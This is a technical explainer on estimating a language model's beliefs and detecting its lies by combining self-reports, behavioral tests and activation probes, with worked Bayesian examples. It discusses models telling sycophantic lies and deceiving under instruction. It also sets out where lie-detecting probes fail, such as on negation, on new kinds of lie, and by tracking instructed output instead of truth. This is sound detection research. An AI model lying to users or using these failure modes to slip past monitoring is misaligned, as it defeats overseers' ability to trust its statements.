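# Combining self-report, behavior and internal probes to estimate what a language model believes

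## What a model's belief is, and three ways to measure it

Large language models are programs that learn from text to predict the next word, and most are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers often want to know what such a model believes, meaning how confident it is that a proposition is true, which can differ from what it says about that proposition. On the usual definition, a model lies when it makes a statement it believes is false, so detecting a lie requires estimating what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives a more everyday example, in which a company has a model interview job candidates. The model recommends one of them and gives reasons, and the company wants to know whether those reasons influenced the recommendation.

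Evidence of what a model believes comes from its answers to direct questions (self-report), what it does on tasks where the belief matters (behavior), and the numerical activity inside it while it processes text (activations).

Suppose a programmer asks a coding model to repair a function in a payroll program, then asks whether the function now handles leap years correctly. The model answers that it is 95% sure it does. Later, while working on another part of the program, the model writes its own leap-year calculation instead of calling the function it repaired. Meanwhile, a classifier trained to tell true sentences from false ones using only the model's activations gives "the function now handles leap years correctly" a probability of 0.6. The model's answer suggests that it believes the function works, its later behavior suggests that it doesn't, and the classifier's probability is too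 close to 0.5 to suggest much either way.

### The channels and their errors

A self-report is the model's answer when someone asks what it believes, or whether its last statement was honest. The answer is only text, and it can be insincere, for instance because training has rewarded the model for reassuring people. It can also be uninformed, since a model can produce "95%" without drawing on whatever state governs its other choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options with graded attributes, then compared the attribute a model named as most important with the one that drove its choices, as inferred from the choices themselves. The self-reports only partly identified the attribute driving the choices.

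A model's answers also depend on who is asking. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model science and mathematics questions with no other text and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again after a short biography in which the user claimed, say, a doctorate in mathematics and named a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a sycophantic lie. That label assumes the model's belief stayed the same, but a mathematician's opinion is evidence, so the belief may have changed too. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) found that prompts sometimes seem to alter what a model believes, which is one reason it is so hard to prove that a test model is lying.

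A behavioral test infers the belief from what the model does or says on tasks where the belief matters but nobody asks about it. However, the model's choices depend on its goals as well as its beliefs. The coding model may be quite sure of its function and still write a fresh calculation because it favors self-contained code. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, though the two will behave very differently.

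With people, economists can get around this by paying for accuracy. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who announces a probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the proposition turns out true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it turns out false. Someone whose actual degree of belief is *p* therefore expects

$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)(1-x^2)$$

The slope of the expected payment in *x* is 2(*p* − *x*), so the payment is highest when *x* equals *p*. A person who is 70% sure expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 and only 70 cents from announcing certainty. A language model can't collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care if it could.

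Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. This text counts as behavior because it doesn't answer a question about the model's beliefs. It also may not match what the model's activations encode. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes classifiers that predict the final answer from activations during the reasoning. Ordinary linear classifiers, which look at one position in the text at a time, did little better than chance. Classifiers that pooled activations across the whole sequence succeeded in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's. However, these classifiers predict the answer the model will give, which may differ from what it believes if it is about to lie.

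An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. Its characteristic error is to find information that the model never uses. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives an example. The text came from a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits symbols. An ideal observer of the symbols would assign a probability to each hidden state, and a probe could recover those probabilities very well from the activations of a small model, OLMo-2-1B. But when the experimenters overwrote the activations, even the model's entire internal state at that point, the model's predictions did not change as expected, so nothing downstream depended on the information the probe had found.

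### Training a probe and scoring a detector

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a typical recipe. They took 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and ran each through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers of computation. At a given layer they recorded the activations at the sentence's last token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), which come to 4,096 numbers. From these they subtracted the average over the training sentences, leaving a list *h*. The probe is another list of 4,096 numbers, *w*, and its output is

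$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A weighted sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts *w* until the outputs fit the labels on 1,116 of the sentences, and the other 478 are used to test the probe. The probe takes only the activations as input, not the text. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because moving the activations along it raises the probe's probability for "true".

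*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe could find such a direction in noise by replacing the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe all scored 1.0 with the trained weights, but between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random ones, where 0.5 is chance.

That scale is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a detector ranks cases. Suppose a lie detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest statements the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. A value near 0 means that the detector separates the two groups well but gives the honest statements the higher scores.

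In use, a detector needs a score threshold above which it flags a statement as a lie. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 lies and 90 of 900 honest statements. Its true positive rate is 80/100, or 0.8, and its false positive rate is 90/900, or 0.1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest statements it doesn't flag, here (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.9, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1, most of the flagged statements in this example are honest (90 of 170).

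### Two accounts of belief

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and the answer affects how much self-report, behavior and internal probes can each show. Interpretationists define belief in terms of behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder turn this definition into a statistical test of whether a single inferred number can predict a model's answers and decisions.

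Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, defends the general approach but argues that predictability isn't enough for belief, since a pendulum is perfectly predictable and believes nothing. The predictions must come from describing the system as an at least somewhat rational agent, an idea Wilder takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Decision theory makes this idea precise. Savage's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough acts as if it were maximizing expected utility under some probability measure, and that measure can then count as its beliefs. The method needs a standard of rationality because any behavior fits some sufficiently strange mix of beliefs and desires. The coding model, for example, might be certain that its function works and want, for no reason, never to call it. Different prompts can bring out different characters, and Wilder leaves open whether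 the beliefs then belong to the underlying model, the model together with its instructions, or the model together with a whole conversation.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that on many accounts a belief requires no particular internal state. They examine a language model's internals anyway because its behavior provides little evidence compared with a person's, and because researchers can observe and even edit those internals directly. They wrote this when models did little except produce text in conversations. Models now work for long stretches as agents, so their behavior provides more evidence than it did, but researchers still have far better access to their internals than to a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false (or with some level of confidence) and that the model uses to produce its output.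 They set four conditions for such a representation, which can each be met to varying degrees.

The first is accuracy. On subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, the representation should mostly be right, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. This restricts the test to settled facts and rules out contested claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though people would like to know whether a model believes them.

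Coherence requires the representation to follow logic and probability and to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a method that works on two sentences should also work on their conjunction. Testers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities assigned to even and odd should add up to 1.

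Uniformity means that one way of decoding a model's beliefs should work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic demand. A model that tracked truth differently in each domain would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could decode them in a new domain.

Use requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces its output. Experimenters can test this by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes as expected. In one toy example, a model asked what to take out in the rain recommends an umbrella. If experimenters push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, it should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper.

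In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss both internal representations and dispositions to act. Smith and colleagues use a pragmatic, interpretationist definition and think an explicit representation may be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary. The coding model's "95%" is not itself the belief on any of these views. An interpretationist would treat that answer as another action to predict, along with the odd decision to rewrite the calculation. Herrmann and Levinstein would first ask whether the direction behind the probe's 0.6 meets their conditions.

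Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four. They trained linear probes on the model's main stream of activations and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. To test use, they steered the models by adding to the activations along a probe's direction, and this reliably changed the models' later behavior. They measured coherence with calibrated probes and by testing probes on other datasets, and found it only moderate. Uniformity held when the probes had been trained on diverse data. The results were most encouraging for the attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard take the results to support attributing beliefs to models on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires little more than that a state play the right role in the system.

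Ideally, a single direction would pass every test, but Ying and colleagues found that a general truth direction, which worked across all their domains, failed on use. They separated it from directions specific to one domain, and steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each while comparing how probable it made right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The effects are small, and Ying and colleagues suspect that the general direction did badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which the questions did not involve. Still, a direction can be good for monitoring a model without being part of what drives the model's behavior.

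### Does a truth probe find belief?

The best-known objection to reading beliefs from activations comes from earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on true and false sentences, and the probes classified new ones with high accuracy, but none of the sentences contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even with some negated sentences in the training data, which showed that the probes had not been detecting truth.

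Training a probe requires sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and on such sentences many other properties coincide with truth, such as "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners". A probe that learned one of these properties instead would get the same score. Adding negations to a dataset is easy, but separating truth from every such property is much harder. Training without labels and requiring only logical consistency, as Collin Burns and colleagues did, doesn't help much, because "believed by most Westerners" can be about as consistent as truth.

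The replies on negation itself are fairly strong. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though the test was lenient because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. They conclude that the probes failed because weaker models do not represent truth consistently, and that simple probes are good enough. Poulis and colleagues found that depth matters as well. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on plain sentences had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. It almost always ranked false sentences above true ones, as a probe would if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". The problem was gone by the middle layers, but the change was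 still under way at layer 12, close to where Bao and colleagues probed their 8-billion-parameter models, which may explain some of their failures.

The same probes also did badly on sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five city names. A probe trained on a two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on five-city sentences reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the answer, but along a different direction. Probes trained on one- or two-step arithmetic did poorly on three-step problems. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the original one.

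For lie detection, the worrying failures occur when a model has a reason to say something false. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that probes trained on plain and negated sentences also work on sentences with "and" or "or" and on open-domain facts. According to Ying and colleagues, the same paper shows that when a model is instructed to deceive, the probes track the instructed output instead of the truth. In such a case the probe only duplicates the self-report. Ying and colleagues' own probes transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, but their AUROC fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Training on all the domains together raised performance again, so a general direction exists, but finding it required examples of the kind of lie the probe was meant to catch. Ying and colleagues warn that even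 a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a different doubt, which better training data would not easily remove. People sometimes accept a proposition without believing it. A defense lawyer may assume the client is innocent and reason coherently from that assumption while privately unsure. An accepted proposition guides action and coheres with others, so a representation of acceptance could meet much the same conditions as one of belief. But belief responds to evidence and stays stable across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede think that probes are far too coarse to detect this difference, and that researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

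For the coding model, that might mean telling it that a wrong date will cost somebody a month's pay, giving it no new information about the function, and seeing whether it still relies on its repair. Even this would not be decisive, because a model that really is 95% sure has good reason to double-check once mistakes become expensive. The tester would need another measure of its confidence to tell whether that had changed or only its willingness to rely on the repair.

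## How signals are combined, and an early test on factual questions

When the channels disagree, as they did about the leap-year function, a tester has to decide how much weight to give each one. The simplest case is a yes/no question, such as whether a model was lying when it made a statement. Bayes' theorem gives an exact rule for that case if the tester knows how often each channel errs.

### The log-odds rule

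The tester starts from a prior, the probability that the statement is a lie before looking at any evidence. Dividing it by the probability that the statement is honest gives the prior odds. If $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are the readings of *k* channels, then

$$\frac{P(\text{lie} \mid e_1,\dots,e_k)}{P(\text{honest} \mid e_1,\dots,e_k)} = \frac{P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(e_1,\dots,e_k \mid \text{lie})}{P(e_1,\dots,e_k \mid \text{honest})}$$

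The last factor is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable these readings are if the model lied than if it was honest. Estimating it directly would take labeled examples of every combination of readings. The job is much easier if the channels are conditionally independent, meaning that among lies alone, or honest statements alone, one channel's error carries no information about another's. The joint probabilities are then products, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

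$$\log \frac{P(\text{lie} \mid e_1,\dots,e_k)}{P(\text{honest} \mid e_1,\dots,e_k)} = \log \frac{P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{honest})} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{P(e_i \mid \text{lie})}{P(e_i \mid \text{honest})}$$

Suppose that 10% of a model's statements in some setting are lies. The model denies lying about one of them, but a behavioral test and an activation probe both flag it. With invented but plausible error rates, the evidence looks like this:

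| Reading | Probability if lying | Probability if honest | Likelihood ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model denies lying | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| Behavioral test flags it | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 1.79 |
| Probe flags it | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 2.64 |

The prior odds are 1 to 9, and their logarithm is −2.20. Adding the three logs to this gives 2.03, or odds of about 7.6 to 1, which is an 88% probability that the statement is a lie. This result depends heavily on the prior. If only 1% of statements were lies, the same three readings would give a probability of 41%.

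On its own, the denial would lower the probability only from 10% to about 8%, because most liars deny lying too. A confession would have a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.02, or 10, and would raise the probability from 10% to 53% with no other evidence. But this depends on false confessions being rare. If aggressive questioning made honest models confess 20% of the time as well, the ratio would be 1 and a confession would not change the probability.

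### When channels share errors

The sum is wrong if two channels react to the same thing. For example, the behavioral test and the probe might both respond to fiction in the conversation, whether or not the model is lying. Suppose each keeps its error rates from the table, but both flag the same statement in 50% of lies and 4% of honest cases. The two flags together then have a likelihood ratio of 12.5 instead of 84, and the final probability falls from 88% to 53%. The ratio drops because independent channels would both flag only 0.5% of honest cases.

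Without the behavioral test, the denial and the probe's flag would have given 56%, so the behavioral test's flag now makes a lie slightly less likely. If the probe had flagged the statement and the behavioral test had not, the ratio would be 0.20/0.01, or 20, and the probability of a lie would be 64%. When channels are correlated, disagreement can be stronger evidence of a lie than agreement. Because nearly all of the probe's false alarms coincide with false alarms from the behavioral test, a flag from the probe alone is probably not a false alarm.

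There is some evidence that real channels share errors. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) sampled eight answers to each question from models of up to 14 billion parameters, picked one right and one wrong answer, and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu built a simple probe from the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers, without using the model's judgments. When applied to a new subject, the probe tended to score wrong answers that the model had confidently endorsed above right answers that it had confidently rejected. This happened in all eight comparisons (four models, each with a probe built on mathematics and tested on film trivia, and the reverse). The AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.87, where values above 0.5 mean that the probe tended to follow the model's judgment over the truth.

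The probe and the self-report go wrong together whenever the model is sincerely mistaken, which is a problem for catching factual errors. But their agreement may be a good sign for measuring belief, since both may be reflecting what the model believes. Conditional independence allows this kind of agreement and rules out only a shared source of error beyond the belief itself. Lu's data can't settle whether the agreement comes from belief or from a shared source of error, because the probe may be detecting a readiness to endorse answers rather than a belief that they are correct.

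A low correlation between two signals doesn't prove that they carry independent information either, because a signal that is mostly noise will correlate weakly with any other. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a correlation of only 0.086 between the stated confidence of Qwen2.5 models and a probe trained to predict whether repeated answers to a question would agree. But the stated confidence was barely consistent across three ways of asking for it, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.25. When the models were asked for a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher.

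### Averaging, stacking and gating

Testers rarely know all the error rates that the log-odds rule needs, so they often use a simpler method, such as a weighted average. This multiplies each channel's probability by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. The average can't be higher than the highest channel's probability or lower than the lowest. If two independent channels each put the probability of a lie at 0.8 and the prior is 50%, the log-odds rule gives 0.94 and the average gives 0.8. If one channel duplicates the other, 0.8 is the right answer. Averaging is therefore a cautious choice when nobody knows how much the channels overlap.

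Averaging signals can cancel errors. *Grounding Probes* (2026) blended a text-based detector of unsupported claims with a probe on the activations of a second model that reads the text. The detector had an AUROC of 0.864 and the probe 0.894, while the blend reached 0.924. Since the probe reads the second model rather than the one that wrote the text, this result is evidence about averaging, not about what either model believes.

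Stacking, which David Wolpert introduced in 1992, learns the combination from labeled examples. The usual version is a logistic regression that takes one score $z_i$ from each channel:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{honest})} = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

If the scores are log likelihood ratios, the log-odds rule is the special case of the weighted sum where every weight is 1 and *b* is the prior log-odds. When two channels are copies of each other, training can give each a weight of one half, so that their shared evidence counts once. A weighted sum can't represent the example above, where a flag from the behavioral test counts toward a lie if the probe raises no flag and against a lie if it does. That requires an extra term for the combination, or a more flexible method such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees. In stacking, the second-stage classifier has to learn from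 scores on examples that the probe did not train on, because scores on the probe's own training examples overstate its accuracy.

With gating, a channel counts only under stated conditions. A tester might use the self-report only when it is a confession, or a probe only on the kinds of statement for which it has passed a check. In the formula above, a channel's weight drops to zero when its conditions aren't met. A detector entered in a 2026 lie-detection contest used both averaging and gating. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests a related idea, choosing a probe according to the type of deception. On synthetic examples of 16 types, the matching probe beat a general-purpose one for 12 types, but was among the three best probes for only eight. But the tester has to know what kind of deception to expect.

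### Calibration and new kinds of lie

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the statements with a score of 0.7 are lies. If the scores aren't calibrated, an overconfident channel can outweigh the others when they are combined. A calibrated probability still depends on the share of positive cases in the data used to calibrate it. Dividing its odds by the odds of a positive case in that data gives a likelihood ratio and removes the prior, which would otherwise be counted once for every channel. The probe gave "the function now handles leap years correctly" a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. If half the calibration sentences were true, the likelihood ratio is also 1.5, which is weak evidence that the model believes the function works. If 90% were true, the odds in that data are 9, so the ratio is 1.5/9, or one sixth, which is evidence against the model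 believing it.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and observed frequency. A low value can mislead, because a method can achieve it by giving every question the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar effect on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. After recalibration, stated confidence had a lower calibration error (0.037) than the agreement among ten sampled answers (0.070), mostly because it stayed near 28% for every question.

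The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, captures what calibration error misses. It splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate questions with different outcomes, and uncertainty depends only on how often each outcome occurs overall. Agreement among samples had twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032), which gave it a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171; lower is better). The probe's Brier score was between the two, at 0.152.

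Calibration and fitted weights are reliable only on data similar to the data used to fit them. The earlier truth-direction probe had 4,096 weights and only 1,116 training sentences, so many different directions would have fitted those sentences perfectly. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) gives this as one reason a lie probe can be nearly perfect on familiar data and worse than chance elsewhere. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on one special kind of lie was almost perfect on that kind but had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A stacked detector fitted on that kind of lie would give the probe a large positive weight, which would push the combined score in the wrong direction on ordinary statements. The log-odds rule has the same problem because its likelihood ratios also come from particular examples. However, it lets a tester adjust the prior separately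 when lies become more or less common.

### Learning error rates without labels

Lies are hard to label because that requires knowing what the model believes. But we can sometimes estimate the channels' error rates from their votes alone, and simple counting shows when this is possible.

Two yes/no channels can produce four combinations of answers. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to 1, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns (the share of lies and each channel's true and false positive rates), so infinitely many solutions fit. Three channels can produce eight combinations, which give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. If the channels' errors are independent, these frequencies are just enough to determine the unknowns.

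Conditional independence makes this work because it leaves only one reason for two channels to agree more often than chance, which is that both track the truth. If π is the share of lies, and channel *i* flags a share $t_i$ of the lies and $f_i$ of the honest statements, the covariance between two channels' votes is

$$\text{Cov}(v_i, v_j) = \pi(1-\pi)(t_i - f_i)(t_j - f_j)$$

Two channels give only one such equation, so the tester can't distinguish a good channel paired with a poor one from two mediocre ones. Three channels give three equations, enough to find each channel's quality for a given π, and the share of statements that all three flag then determines π. Swapping "lie" and "honest" throughout gives a second solution that fits equally well, so the tester has to assume that the channels are better than chance.

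Dawid and Skene proposed this approach in 1979 for estimating patients' true responses from conflicting records. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes it as a naive Bayes model, which makes the same assumption as the log-odds rule, and calls it a workhorse for combining paid annotators' labels. Smolin and Wilder use a similar idea to look for a single number behind a model's answers and decisions, but that number is a degree of belief rather than a yes/no truth.

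With three channels, solving the equations uses up all the data, leaving none to test the assumption that the channels are independent. In the version of the worked example with milder overlap, the behavioral test and the probe both flag 45% of lies and 2% of honest statements. Treating all three channels as independent then gives a lie rate of 13% instead of 10% and a false positive rate for the probe of 2% instead of 5%. These estimates look plausible, but they make the two overlapping channels appear more accurate than they are, because the method counts their shared errors as correct answers.

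A strong overlap can produce impossible answers. With the original 50% and 4%, the same equations give the probe a false positive rate of −0.7%, so no three independent channels could have produced those votes. In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) found a subtler sign of correlated errors. The share of lies in any finite sample is a ratio of whole numbers, so a solution containing an irrational square root shows that the errors were correlated. They admit that this has limited practical use, since real classifiers nearly always have at least slightly correlated errors. Even when neither sign appears, the votes of three channels aren't enough to confirm that their errors are independent.

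Four yes/no channels give 15 independent frequencies and nine unknowns, which leaves six frequencies for checking the assumption. Hui and Walter's 1980 method needs only two channels, but it requires two groups of cases with different shares of positives. That gives six frequencies and six unknowns. A tester could compare conversations in which the model has a motive to lie with conversations in which it doesn't. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses the same structure, but to recalibrate an ordinary classifier. Applying it to lies is harder because each channel must have the same error rates in both groups, and a motive to lie may well change them.

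### An early ensemble on factual questions

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first direct tests of combining a language model's answers with a probe. Earlier work had found that probes on a model's activations were slightly more accurate than its answers, and some researchers had concluded that models "lie". Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether probes and answers disagreed for other reasons.

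They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, models that were already old, and turned three datasets into yes/no tasks. BoolQ has general questions taken from web searches, SciQ has science exam questions, and CREAK has true and false claims written by crowdworkers. To query a model, they compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Their probe was a linear classifier on the model's final layer, trained on question-and-answer pairs to tell right from wrong. They then averaged the two:

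$$p_{\text{ensemble}}(a \mid q) = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(a \mid q) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{query}}(a \mid q)$$

Here *q* is the question and *a* is a possible answer. The researchers chose the weight λ using 500 validation examples from each dataset and measured accuracy on separate test questions.

| Accuracy (%) | Query | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
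| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The combination beat the probe in four of the six cases, but only the SciQ gains are large enough to be interesting. On CREAK, querying the model performed close to chance, so it added little to the probe. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each experiment and thought that a better one might change the CREAK results substantially. The comparison also favored the probe, which was trained on thousands of labeled examples, while the model answered without any. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, querying it beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but did worse by 1.7 on BoolQ.

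Their classification of disagreements between the model and the probe has held up better than their accuracy figures. In model confabulation, the model is confident of a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In "deception", the model is confident of the wrong answer while the probe is confident of the right one. They put the word in quotation marks because they regard this pattern as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe are each more accurate on different questions, which is why averaging them is worthwhile.

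Most of the disagreements were cases of confabulation or heterogeneity. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, because it gave uncertain predictions where the model was confidently wrong. So when a self-report and a probe conflict, the tester should check the confidence of each before suspecting a lie.

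### Hidden knowledge and newer combined scorers

Later work has tried to measure how much models know beyond what they say. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair right answers to a question with plausible wrong ones, and define knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. They call knowledge hidden if a method that reads the model's activations does better than every method that uses only its output probabilities. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 obscure facts, such as who published a record, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

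The probe beat the best output-based method by 40% on average, but by 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. When asked to check the candidate answers, Gemma rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

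Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most such knowledge is less hidden than it seems. They asked a small Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the gap between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" did so with an AUROC of 0.89. The "yes" score was always higher, but by less when the conclusion was invalid. Changing only the threshold for a "yes" answer raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

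This suggests a way to diagnose a conflict between a model's answers and a probe, if the tester can see the output probabilities. If those probabilities rank the cases well, the model's threshold is off and the probe is unnecessary. If only the probe ranks them well, the answer is present in the activations but does not reach the output. If neither ranks them well, the tester has found no usable signal in either.

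Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings of answers to the same question, which don't depend on a threshold, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap they measured. The difference may come from the task, since recalling an obscure fact is unlike checking an argument whose premises are given. The gap also seems to depend on the model. *LUMOS* (2026) finds that it narrows with scale and, in one setting, reverses for a model with 32 billion parameters. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering helps models recall facts they otherwise fail to produce, with larger gains for weaker models. Adding a probe may therefore improve accuracy less for current models than it did in Liu and colleagues' tests, because current models are much larger and usually reason first.

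Combining signals has generally worked well. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained classifiers to spot wrong answers from token probabilities, agreement among ten sampled answers and the model's assessment of its own answer. Across four models and nine datasets, the best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. They chose the best single score using the test data, which gave it an advantage, though the combination was also the best of four methods. The simpler methods often needed only 100 to 200 labeled answers. Combining only token-probability scores helped in just 11 of 20 settings, probably because those scores are too similar. The combinations still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases when trained on one dataset and tested on another in the same field, but nobody has tested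 whether one trained on mathematics would work on general knowledge.

None of those combinations included activations. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much a probe improves a detector that already uses the available output signals. In one task, models had to recall the catalog number of a cyberattack technique or software weakness. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe alone detected invented numbers with an AUROC of 0.944. The output signals together reached 0.989 without the probe and 0.991 with it. On multiple-choice questions, the probe added 0.028 for Qwen and 0.039 for Llama-3.1-8B when the output signals included the full text of the answer.

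These gains are small, but they were measured on honest mistakes, where the models had no reason to conceal anything. The labels also recorded whether an answer was correct, not whether the model believed it. A lying model might distort both its stated confidence and its repeated answers, in which case a probe could add more.

How the probe is combined with the other signals also matters. Li and colleagues reduced the activations to a single score before stacking it with the other scores. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead added 16,384 activation values to its output-based features, and AUROCs fell from 0.770–0.833 to 0.748–0.793.

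## Inferring one belief from a model's statements and decisions

Beliefs come in degrees. A model may think that a patient probably doesn't have kidney disease and still recommend testing for it, so a tester who wants to combine the model's statements with its decisions has to estimate how likely the model thinks the disease is. Smolin and Wilder treat this probability as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that several noisy answers depend on.

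Suppose a model says that an event has a 60% chance of happening, then turns down a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. At 60%, the bet would gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, and it is worth taking at any probability above one third. The model may not believe the 60% it stated, or it may dislike betting. Both explanations fit these two answers, but comparing the model's answers across many cases can show which is right.

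### A latent degree of belief

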